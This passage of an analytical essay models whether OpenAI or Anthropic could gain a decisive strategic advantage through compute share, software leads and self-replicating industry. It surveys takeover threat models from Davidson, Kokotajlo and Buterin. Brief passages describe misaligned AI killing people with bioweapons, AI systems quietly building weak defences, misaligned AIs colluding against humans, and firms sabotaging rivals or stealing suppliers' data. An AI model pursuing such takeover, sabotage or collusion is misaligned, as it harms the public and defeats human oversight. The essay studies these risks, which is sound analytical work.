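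Both of those figures are probably too low by now. The memo was already circulating in May, before Anthropic disclosed its contracts with Nscale and Lambda. OpenAI also leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), though a site of that size is likely to take years to fill. In November it signed for another 457 MW of AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Patel's forecast requires 22 or 23 GW in 2027 alone, about 49 times the capacity in the AMD contract.

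The payments Anthropic already owes also imply a lower figure than Patel's. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which would rent an average of 5.4 GW at $13 million per megawatt. Patel's path would have the company at about 8 GW halfway through that year. Anthropic can still close the gap with short-term contracts, as it did in 2026, but it would have to pay much higher prices.

The difference is larger for 2028. OpenAI told investors in the memo that it was planning for 30 GW by 2030, while Patel's figures imply about 44 GW for each company by 2028. OpenAI's roughly $750 billion of commitments, spread over four years, would pay for an average of 14 GW at today's price for large contracts.

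In Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025), 85 forecasters estimated that the largest share held by any organisation on 1 January 2028 would be 25.4%. If "held" means owned, this is about what Google already had at the end of 2025. If it means used, the estimate is above the top of Dean's range and well above the 19% that each company gets in the worked run.

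### Where the forecasters part ways

The three forecasts nearly agree up to the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of AI compute is then 31% in Dean's forecast, 36% in Epoch AI's illustration, which starts from the end of 2025, and 37% in Patel's figures. Dean's forecast stops there. During 2028, Epoch AI's path requires the pair to take 53% of new compute, and Patel's upper scenario requires 70–80%. Because of this difference, their combined share at the end of 2028 is 47% on Epoch AI's path and 58% in Patel's upper scenario.

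The higher figure, 75%, would leave little for anyone else. Patel expects China to get under 10% of new compute, though he thinks its share could start to rise in 2028. If China gets 10% and the pair gets 75%, then Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and every other user would have to share the remaining 15%, or about 10 GW. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX's own teams to want half that much in 2027. Google and Meta would have to almost entirely stop expanding their own AI work, or sell chips they had planned to use. The pair seems much more likely to take 50%, which would give them about 44% of the world's compute at the end of 2028. The larger of the two would have 22% to 27%, depending on how they split it.

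The share of the world's new compute going to OpenAI and Anthropic would be the most informative figure. Nobody publishes it, but good proxies should be available before 2028 begins. OpenAI has disclosed its year-end capacity since 2023. It would report about 17 GW for the end of 2027 on Patel's path, or about 12 GW on its own earlier forecast. Anthropic now has to report its compute expenses every quarter. At $13 million per megawatt a year, 17 GW would cost it about $55 billion in the last quarter of 2027, and the memo's 7 to 8 GW would cost about $24 billion. It spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Higher rents would raise its expenses without adding compute, so these dollar figures have to be adjusted for the price of large contracts at the time.

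## How large a share would give a decisive advantage

On the path that seems most plausible, the larger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have 22% to 27% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2028. The share needed for a decisive advantage depends on whether the developer must have more compute than everyone else combined, than its strongest single rival, or than other people need to defend themselves.

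### Outweighing everyone else combined

Suppose a developer controls a fraction *s* of the world's compute, and its software gets *E* times as much useful work from a chip as everyone else's does. In effective compute, the developer then has *s* × *E* against the others' 1 − *s*. It has more than half of the total when

*s* > 1 / (1 + *E*).

| Software advantage, *E* | Share of chips needed for a majority |
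|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 8 | 11% |

With 15% of the chips and an *E* of 8, a developer has 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 units of effective compute against everyone else's 0.85, or 59% of the world's total. To reach half without a software advantage, it would need half of the chips, more than any single company has by 2028 in the forecasts above. OpenAI, with 13% to 16% of running compute at the end of 2026, would need an *E* of between 5 and 7 to reach half, and a developer with 25% would need an *E* of 3.

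*E* depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much its methods improve in that time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the compute a language model needs for a given level of performance about every eight months. If rivals follow the same path a few months later, *E* is the progress the leader made during those months. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. At that pace, a four-month lead makes *E* about 1.4 and the threshold 41%. An *E* of 8 would take three halvings, or a lead of two years, and no developer is that far ahead.

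The required lead would be much shorter if AI systems sped up the research. The scenario *AI 2027* measures this with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms that a company makes in one week with AI's help. Its fictional leader has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and Dean put it at 4 in the first quarter of 2027 and 10 in the second. For a leader that stays four months ahead, the threshold changes as follows:

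| Progress multiplier | Ordinary progress made in four months | *E* | Share of chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 1.4 | 41% |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 1.7 | 37% |
| 4 | 16 months | 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 24 months | 8 | 11% |
| 10 | 40 months | 32 | 3% |

Under the scenario's assumptions, a developer with a sixth of the world's chips would have about 44% of effective compute at a multiplier of 4 and about 67% at a multiplier of 10.

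A software advantage of this size would probably not last. In the scenario's example, a model's training cost halves every year at the ordinary pace. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the methods neared their limits. Once the leader stops improving, its followers catch up and *E* falls back towards 1. A majority that depends on software therefore lasts about as long as the software lead, unless the leader uses the time to get more chips.

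Rivals can also copy a developer's advances. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, gives several examples in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, it published a graph of performance against the compute used. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also collect its output and train their own models on it. Secrecy would protect *E*, but a developer that keeps its best model to itself earns less and can rent fewer chips, so raising *E* this way tends to lower *s*.

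### What the formula leaves out

The formula credits a developer with all of its compute, even though customers direct part of it. Katja Grace pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, that AI systems could together far exceed the capabilities of the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies. Anthropic spent up to 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026. If 27% of the chips in the 15% example served customers, the developer would direct only 43% of the world's effective compute instead of 59%. It could take those chips back, but would lose the revenue that pays for them.

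The rest of the world's compute is also divided among many controllers, and nothing forces them to pool it. At the end of 2026, no rival of OpenAI's has much more than about a tenth of the world's running compute, and much of the remainder is used to rank search results, choose advertisements or serve thousands of small cloud customers. With 1.2 units of effective compute, the developer in the example has 12 times as much as a rival with 10% of the chips. Requiring a developer to have more effective compute than the rest of the world combined is therefore usually too strict.

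*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of AI research in which doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because parallel teams duplicate each other's work. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of effort, a developer with 59% of effective compute, or 1.4 times as much as everyone else combined, would progress only about 20% faster than a perfectly coordinated rest of the world. Uncoordinated rivals would duplicate more work and fall further behind.

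*E* also treats a better model as many copies of a weaker one. The same model of AI research separates efficiency (how much research an AI system does per chip) from capability (how many kinds of task it can do). If only the leader's model can do a task, rivals can't make up for that by adding chips, so the formula understates the leader's advantage. But the formula overstates the advantage if some of the work still needs people. If a tenth of a project takes people as long as before, and AI does the other nine-tenths eight times faster, the project goes only 4.7 times faster. With an *E* of 4.7, the threshold is 18% and the developer with 15% no longer has a majority.

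### The gap behind the leader

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how far the leading project is ahead of the others during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His argument does not require the leader to have more than everyone else combined. In past technological races, according to Grace's summary, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next ones. Followers would have time to copy the leader in a takeoff lasting decades, but in one lasting weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else has begun. Even if a second project starts its takeoff before the first has finished, it may still be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence, because progress is fastest at the end.

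Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the mathematics in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. If every AI system improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio grows. Davidson uses a curve of this type for national economies, in which output at time *t* is

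*Y* / (1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*),

where *Y* is the starting output and *k* sets the speed. The same curve can describe two AI projects, one starting with an ability of 1.1 and the other with 1.0. With *k* at 0.1 and time in months, their abilities become:

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

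For a time, a 10% lead becomes an elevenfold one without any change in who has the chips. Real growth would eventually flatten out, and the follower would then close the gap.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a guest contribution to Grace's guide that a small group with better technology usually falls behind because it still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output at the time.

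The leading developers are much larger now. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a 200-fold increase would bring its spending to the same $10 trillion. That is still an enormous increase, but it is one-fiftieth of the one Christiano had in mind.

A reader of the guide replied that a project might need to match only the armies of the northern hemisphere, not the whole economy. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave his billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets by force than to let it take theirs. That risk matters a great deal for a developer whose chips sit in other companies' data centres, since a government can reach all of them.

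Christiano did accept that a small actor could pull ahead if people suddenly discovered that one resource mattered far more than they had thought. A company with 0.01% of the world's wealth might then turn out to hold 90% of what matters. AI compute could be such a resource, but developers are already bidding hard for chips, so everyone else can see much of the revaluation in rising prices.

### The leader and China in *AI 2027*

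In the *AI 2027* scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader. The Chinese government then gathers the country's AI research into one collective, which soon has almost half of China's AI compute. The government also sends over 80% of new chips to a single site. According to the scenario's summary, that site ends up with 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American developer has.

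By the end of 2027, Dean's forecast gives the unified Chinese effort 12% and the leading American developer 20%. China's total barely changes over the forecast, but the part of it that goes to building advanced AI rises to 90%. The leader has 1.7 times as many chips. If it is also six months ahead, its advantage in effective compute depends mostly on how fast research is moving:

| | *E* from a six-month lead | Leader's effective compute compared with China's |
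|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace of research | 1.7 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Progress multiplier of 4 | 8 | 13 to 1 |

In the ending where the government hands rivals' chips to the leader, the ratio in chips alone rises to about 4 to 1.

China's real position in 2026 is weaker than in the scenario. Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or somewhat more counting smuggled chips, and no single project controls all of it. The leading developer's strongest rivals are therefore American. Anthropic has 7% to 12% of running compute and Google DeepMind about 10%, so OpenAI has at most about twice as many chips as its nearest rival. If Alphabet gave DeepMind its whole fleet, DeepMind would have about 21%, more than OpenAI. To have three times that many chips, a developer would need 63% of the world's total.

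So a decisive gap between the leading companies would have to come from software and become a physical advantage before the others caught up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and lost to opponents whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. For a six-month lead in AI to be worth that much, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as it did before that war. AI systems might design weapons that fast, but someone would still have to build them.

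### Why chips set the pace of research

A developer's software lead also depends on its chips, because a company with more of them can run more experiments. If AI systems take over the thinking, they will have more ideas than there are chips to test them. Dean expected the leading developer to use 35% of its compute for research experiments by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024, but only 6% to run its AI researchers. He kept the share for researchers low because a larger number of them would not have had enough chips to test their ideas. In a fleet of 15 million H100e, these shares are about 5 million for experiments and 1 million for the researchers.

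A developer's share of compute matters less for research if extra thinking can replace experiments. For example, better planning might let a researcher learn from one small test what used to take ten large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour and compute can replace each other, which their model represents with a number, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a developer with enough AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers barely helps past a certain point.

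For values of σ below 1, the model implies a ceiling on how much research effort can grow while compute stays fixed. If compute and labour start out equally important, unlimited labour multiplies effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| σ | Most that unlimited AI researchers can add |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

When compute and research labor are poor substitutes for each other (low σ), compute limits how fast a developer can do research, and that limit rises in proportion to compute. A developer with twice as many chips as its rival can then do research about twice as fast, however many AI researchers the rival runs.

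Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu's other estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. An experiment has to be fairly large to tell a company something about its largest models, so as models grow, the same chips can run fewer useful experiments. They divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. By this measure, research became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable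 from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

If σ is 2.58, a developer with good AI researchers and a modest share of the chips could keep extending its software lead. If σ is near zero, a software lead does not let the developer run more near-frontier experiments, because a better algorithm makes the experiments and the large training run more effective by the same factor. The number of chips then limits the pace of research, and a rival with as many chips can keep up. In that case, an *E* of 8 would be hard to reach, and the low thresholds in the first table would rarely apply in practice.

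Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. The data have only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The weakest input is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu did not observe. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to the final training runs of released models. The categories may not match exactly, but a gap this large makes a constant ratio of one-third hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu say that the estimate based on experiments could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

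On the other hand, adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. This favours the pessimistic estimate, though the better data support the opposing view.

Work from 2026 has refined the question more than it has answered it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks in AI research: human labour, compute for running AI researchers, compute for experiments and compute for training. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability* covers only AI replacing human thinking, and the paper explicitly leaves bottlenecks in training and experimental compute to future research.

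Davidson has tried to forecast the result despite this uncertainty. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he modelled the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and gave about even odds that it would be less than three years. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden modelled the case in which AI systems take over AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years of progress would. If AI progressed three times as fast as it has recently, a rival four months behind would need a year to catch up at the recent pace, and if it progressed ten times as fast, the rival would need more than three years. These probabilities are judgements based on a model whose inputs include the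 same disputed role of compute, so they can't show which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right.

### What others could do with the rest

A developer with most of the world's effective compute could still be unable to dominate the world if others have enough compute to defend themselves. Buterin makes this case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in the world's buildings.

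His main example is disease. Better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Together that is an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles. He similarly argues that an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find many bugs, but if everyone has such tools, software companies will find the bugs before they release the code. To resist manipulation, people would use an AI loyal to them, even one slightly weaker than the AI trying to persuade them. None of these defences has to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter a powerful AI from trying it.

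A defence of this kind might need few chips. Buterin thinks that protecting the people who make the important decisions would be enough at first. At the 1.2 H100e per AI worker assumed earlier, a full-time AI adviser for each of a million politicians, officials and engineers would need 1.2 million H100e, or 3% of what is likely to be running at the end of 2026. If the leader had 90% of the world's compute, everyone else would still have three times what these advisers need. Buterin's argument depends more on the quality of the others' models. He writes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead" and nobody else roughly keeps up.

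Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, but he expects the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business by then. He also thinks that during a fast takeoff a six-month lead is probably too large to defend against, since the stronger AI could find a plan that the weaker one had not thought of, or sabotage its defences. In his view, blocking one quick, complete victory would not be enough, because a country whose power grid resisted every hacking attempt would still have to face an army of robots and drones built by the world's largest economies.

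Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months seems short compared with the years it would take to build that much physical equipment. The disagreement is mostly about how fast factories can grow. The slow expansion of chip supply is some evidence for Davidson, but chips are much harder to make than drones.

A small difference in quality can matter a lot in a direct contest. In a comment on Grace's guide, one reader described a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by the program Rybka, played the stronger program Stockfish. Stockfish won by 3.5 points to 0.5, although its rating was only about 8% higher than Rybka's (3,290 against roughly 3,050). If persuasion worked like chess, Buterin's pairing of a person with a slightly weaker AI would do about as badly against a stronger one. But persuasion probably differs in an important way, because a person who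 is unsure can refuse to decide, while a chess player has to move.

The rest of the world also has to control the AI it relies on. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in the scenario all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, so those systems could choose not to develop the defences that would stop them, or develop poor versions. A company that meant to dominate could do the same. If governments and businesses rented their defensive AI from the leader, their compute would protect them only as long as the leader allowed it. Open-weight models are the main alternative, and Buterin and Kokotajlo both think opposing them becomes riskier if defence depends on other people having good AI.

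Some of the objections apply only when AI systems themselves are trying to take power. Lukas Finnveden, who took part in the discussion, expects that if several companies' AI systems were all misaligned, they might work together against people and divide the gains. Davidson was less sure, because a single AI that made a deal with people could expose the others. When a company directs an obedient AI, its rivals' AI systems don't have that reason to join it, and the rivals have strong reasons to resist. Kokotajlo's case then rests on the possibility that rivals merge or fall too far behind. He said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have traded the lead every few months, while the best open-weight models, which a government or small company could run itself, have been about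 four months behind.

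## From most of the compute to most of the economy

A developer that controlled most of the world's AI compute would still own almost none of the world's factories, mines and power plants. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considered whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world from that position. He thought it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

In his account, the company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, improve its algorithms quickly, and then buy most AI compute because it earns more from each chip than its rivals do. Lobbying or sabotage could prolong the monopoly. The company then has to use its AI workers to accumulate physical capital (machines, buildings and equipment) until it owns more than half of the world's total, and it has to do this before another developer catches up. At that point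 it could produce more than everyone else combined, and might gain a decisive strategic advantage without a war.

The monopoly requires much more than a majority of effective compute, because Davidson assumes that the company controls almost 100% of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. With 25% of the chips, a developer needs software just over three times as efficient as everyone else's to hold a majority. To reach 99%, its software would need to be about 300 times as efficient, which would take more than five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

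His argument therefore depends on a software intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI systems improve AI algorithms without needing more chips. This can continue as long as doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Davidson estimated that if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would give a developer roughly a millionfold advantage in effective compute.

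### Growth that widens a lead

If the American and British economies both keep doubling every 30 years, the American economy will stay about eight times the size of the British one. Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the work people do) to change this, because people could then use economic output to buy more labour. The growth rate would rise with the size of the economy, as in the formula above for two AI projects.

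On a curve of this kind, the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, a fixed number of years behind. A footnote in the Forethought essay gives the example of one economy 50% larger than another. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, it is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the larger economy is 2⁷ = 128 times as large as the smaller one, or more than 99% of the two combined.

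History gives this some support. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings probably took millennia, according to Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. But it also warns that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable, so this pattern can hold for only a limited period. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they left open how strictly governments would regulate and how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth.

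### Why the others' trade matters

If countries trade, the size that determines growth is that of the whole trading bloc. Suppose the leader produces 40 units a year and everyone else produces 60, and each separate economy grows along Davidson's curve with *k* at 0.001 and time in years. After 15 years:

| Starting position | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has 40, and five others have 12 each and don't trade | 100 | 73 | 58% |
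| Leader has 40, and the others trade as a bloc of 60 | 100 | 600 | 14% |
| Leader has 60, and the others trade as a bloc of 40 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The leader therefore has to produce more than half of world output before growing alone is a viable strategy. Davidson thinks a country could get there. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold and everyone else's stayed the same, the United States would produce 72% of the world total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

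A company starts with a much smaller share of the economy. Anthropic's revenue run rate of $81 billion is about 0.08% of the world's $100 trillion output, and an eightfold rise would still leave it under 1%. It also buys nearly everything it needs from others, so it can't withdraw from trade while it catches up. But others would badly want its AI workers, which would give it a stronger bargaining position than its size suggests.

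### Nine doublings in nine months

Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times its yearly output. No company could buy half of that, so a company that wanted half would have to build machines that build more machines. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, so its capital would have to double about once a month.

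The same calculation works for any starting point. If the company begins with *K* trillion dollars of capital and has a lead of length *T*, the longest doubling time that still succeeds is

*T* / log₂(400 / *K*).

With $10 trillion, the company needs log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 doublings. That is one doubling every 1.7 months over nine months, or one every 6.8 months over three years.

| Starting capital | Doublings needed | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 9 months | Lead of 3 years |
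|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 0.6 months | 0.8 months | 3.4 months |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 0.7 months | 1.0 months | 4.2 months |
| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 1.1 months | 1.7 months | 6.8 months |

A longer lead helps the company much more than extra capital does. A lead four times as long allows a doubling time four times as long, while ten times the capital, $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, lengthens the allowable doubling time by only about 60%. Even $1 trillion is slightly more than the seven largest AI spenders together plan to invest in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware.

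The formula holds the rest of the world's capital constant, which is reasonable for nine months but less so for three years. If that capital doubled every four years, a company starting with $10 trillion and a three-year lead would need to double its own every 5.9 months instead of every 6.8.

It also counts all capital equally, including assets that do little to produce more machines. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion contributed to that kind of growth, the company would have to pass only $40 trillion, and starting with $1 trillion would be equivalent to starting with $10 trillion in the table. Davidson accepted that the rest of the world would not use all its capital for growth, but thought this roughly offset his assumption that the company could acquire as much as $1 trillion.

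### How fast machines could build machines

When he wrote the essay, Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion.

Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar rate from American government data. The 2017 input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each uses. Binder assumed that robots and AI do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it produces, then used a method developed by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. In this model, output doubled roughly once a year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half of it.

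Today's growth is much slower because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them. Binder assumed no new technology, so he thinks the true rate would be higher. His estimate isn't fully independent of Davidson's, since he commented on Davidson's essay before it came out. Construction delays make little difference. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's longer series, gives growth of 0.68 a year with delays included, which is still a doubling in about a year.

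The economy would take longer to reach that pace from where it is now. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a small automated sector that reinvests all its net output and also receives a fraction *s* of the existing economy's output each year. If the sector's capital grows at rate *g*, and an economy needs capital worth *v* years of output, then the automated sector matches the existing economy after

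ln(1 + *g* × *v* / *s*) / *g* years.

With *g* at 0.68, Davidson's *v* of 4, and a fifth of world output invested, it would take about 3.9 years. A company investing $1 trillion a year, or 1% of world output, would need about 8.2 years.

Binder also gets exponential growth, because he holds technology fixed. A two-year head start gives a country four times the production of an otherwise identical rival, and the ratio then stays at four. A nine-month head start gives it only 1.7 times as much. For a lead to widen as Davidson describes, machines must also get better at reproducing themselves as their number grows.

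In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill made a case that doubling times could reach a week. They expected the process to begin with AI systems directing human workers, continue with robots that can build more robots, and end with atomic-scale manufacturing. A company that wanted to outgrow the world within nine months would have to get past the first stage almost immediately.

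They also argued that an economy twice as large as its rival's might be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. That would greatly reduce the economic lead needed for dominance. But size alone can't create such a technological lead, since the same rule would put the United States 90 years ahead of Britain. The argument works only if the larger economy's extra output comes from better technology that its rival can't copy.

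### When the clock starts

Davidson later corrected his essay. He had looked at how fast physical capital could double immediately after AGI, and a commenter asked why he hadn't chosen a later point, when AI would be more capable. He had originally reasoned that the company must own most of the world's capital by the time its rivals also have AGI. Otherwise the rivals, with more factories, would build more machines in their next doubling than the company had ever built. They would learn more from building them and so improve their technology faster.

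In the discussion under the Forethought essay, he concluded that the clock should start later, when the software intelligence explosion has run its course and the company's AI is close to the limits of what better algorithms can do. The race ends when a rival gets equally good AI. The later start helps the company because more capable AI would design its robots, and the company would have had longer to experiment with them.

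Davidson's later figures were also less generous to the company. He thought the most plausible scenarios had a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of capital, and robots that double once a month at the start of the period and faster later on. The result depends heavily on how much faster:

| How the doubling time changes | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|
| Stays at one month | 10.6 months |
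| Halves after every six doublings | about 6 months |
| Halves after every three doublings | about 4 months |

If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, or 4% of the rest of the world's capital. If it halved after every three doublings, the company would win with two months to spare. Davidson suggested a fuller model in which the growth rate of technology is

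(*K*^*a* × *C*^*b*)^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *K* is physical capital, *C* is cognitive labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* add up to 1, and λ reflects the advantage of running experiments one after another. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, so it largely determines how quickly the doubling time falls. He gave no values for these exponents. His overall judgement was that he would still bet against the company, though by a smaller margin than before.

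Kokotajlo was more optimistic about the company's chances. He thought that within three months superhuman AI might develop machines far smaller and faster to copy than ordinary robots, and put the chance between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Neither offered an engineering argument for a particular doubling time, so they left open a range from a month or less to a year. The company would succeed at some doubling times in that range and fail at others.

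### Copying the leader

The objection that most troubled Davidson was that technology spreads to other countries. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt inventions that others had already made. A leading country would have a hard time preventing this, because its companies would compete to sell AI and robots abroad and its government would have to ban many profitable sales to stop them. Much of the new equipment would also be built abroad, since foreign factories have most of the workers and machines that AI would need.

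Davidson thinks this objection applies less to a company, because one management can refuse any deal that teaches its competitors too much. But this assumes the company already has a monopoly. When several developers sell similar models, as in late 2026, a factory owner refused by one can buy from another.

Even with a monopoly, the company might leak technology through the products it sells. Kokotajlo argued that this would hardly matter. If AI were speeding up progress a hundredfold, human engineers taking apart the leader's robots would still work at human speed, and the technology would be obsolete by the time they copied it. Davidson replied that the engineers would also have AI, either an older rival model or the leader's own, and that copying a finished product is easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo thought an AI six months behind during an explosion would be too weak to help much.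 Both expected rivals to catch up in technology eventually, but they disagreed about whether the leader's factories would be far ahead by then.

### Who already owns the machines

Wide ownership of physical capital is a bigger problem for a company than for a country. A leading country starts with its own factories, power stations and engineers, while an AI developer starts with data centres, many of them owned by others. To grow quickly, the developer needs other companies' equipment and knowledge, and those companies can ask for a large share of the gains.

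Davidson used ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, as his main example. If the leading developer offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and work with the second developer. Kokotajlo thought the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson answered that much of the knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. ASML also built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so replacing the factories would take even a much more efficient newcomer months, which could decide the outcome of a race that lasts six to nine months.

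He conceded that the leader would be much stronger if it could keep rivals from building equally good AI for years, for example through sabotage. ASML would then have no rival developer to wait for, and with a three-year lead, $1 trillion of capital would need to double only every 4.2 months.

Kokotajlo thinks the company could build a robot economy without fighting the rest of the world for machines. It could sell software, drugs and consulting, and spend the revenue on raw materials and labour until that economy needed nothing from outside. It could then stop trading. The trade objection therefore matters most while the company still depends on its suppliers, who may not recognise in time that they are helping to replace themselves.

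### Governments

A company would need governments to stay out of its way, while a country that led in AI would have its own government's support. Davidson expects governments to bring antitrust cases and to have strong national security reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could use it to make weapons. The company's factories would also have to be on some government's territory, and that government could tax their output, limit what they do, or seize them.

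In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argued that holding back growth would be unstable, since a country that restricted robots would fall behind those that welcomed them. This competition between governments makes an industrial explosion harder to prevent. But it also makes the explosion likely to happen in several countries at once, with different owners, which would make it harder for a single company to get more than half of the total.

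Governments might also help the leading developer. Kokotajlo imagined a company persuading the US government to combine all AI compute in one project to beat China, with the company's own models and managers in charge. Davidson thought politics usually moves more slowly than that, and that the government would prefer several suppliers. In such a project, officials might also take control away from the company's leaders.

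Nuclear weapons also limit how far a larger economy can dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson accepted that his essay should have addressed this. He replied that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' nuclear forces, and that an economy that spread into space would control most of the long-run future anyway. A private company is in a weaker position than the United States, because it has no nuclear weapons and is subject to the laws of governments that have them.
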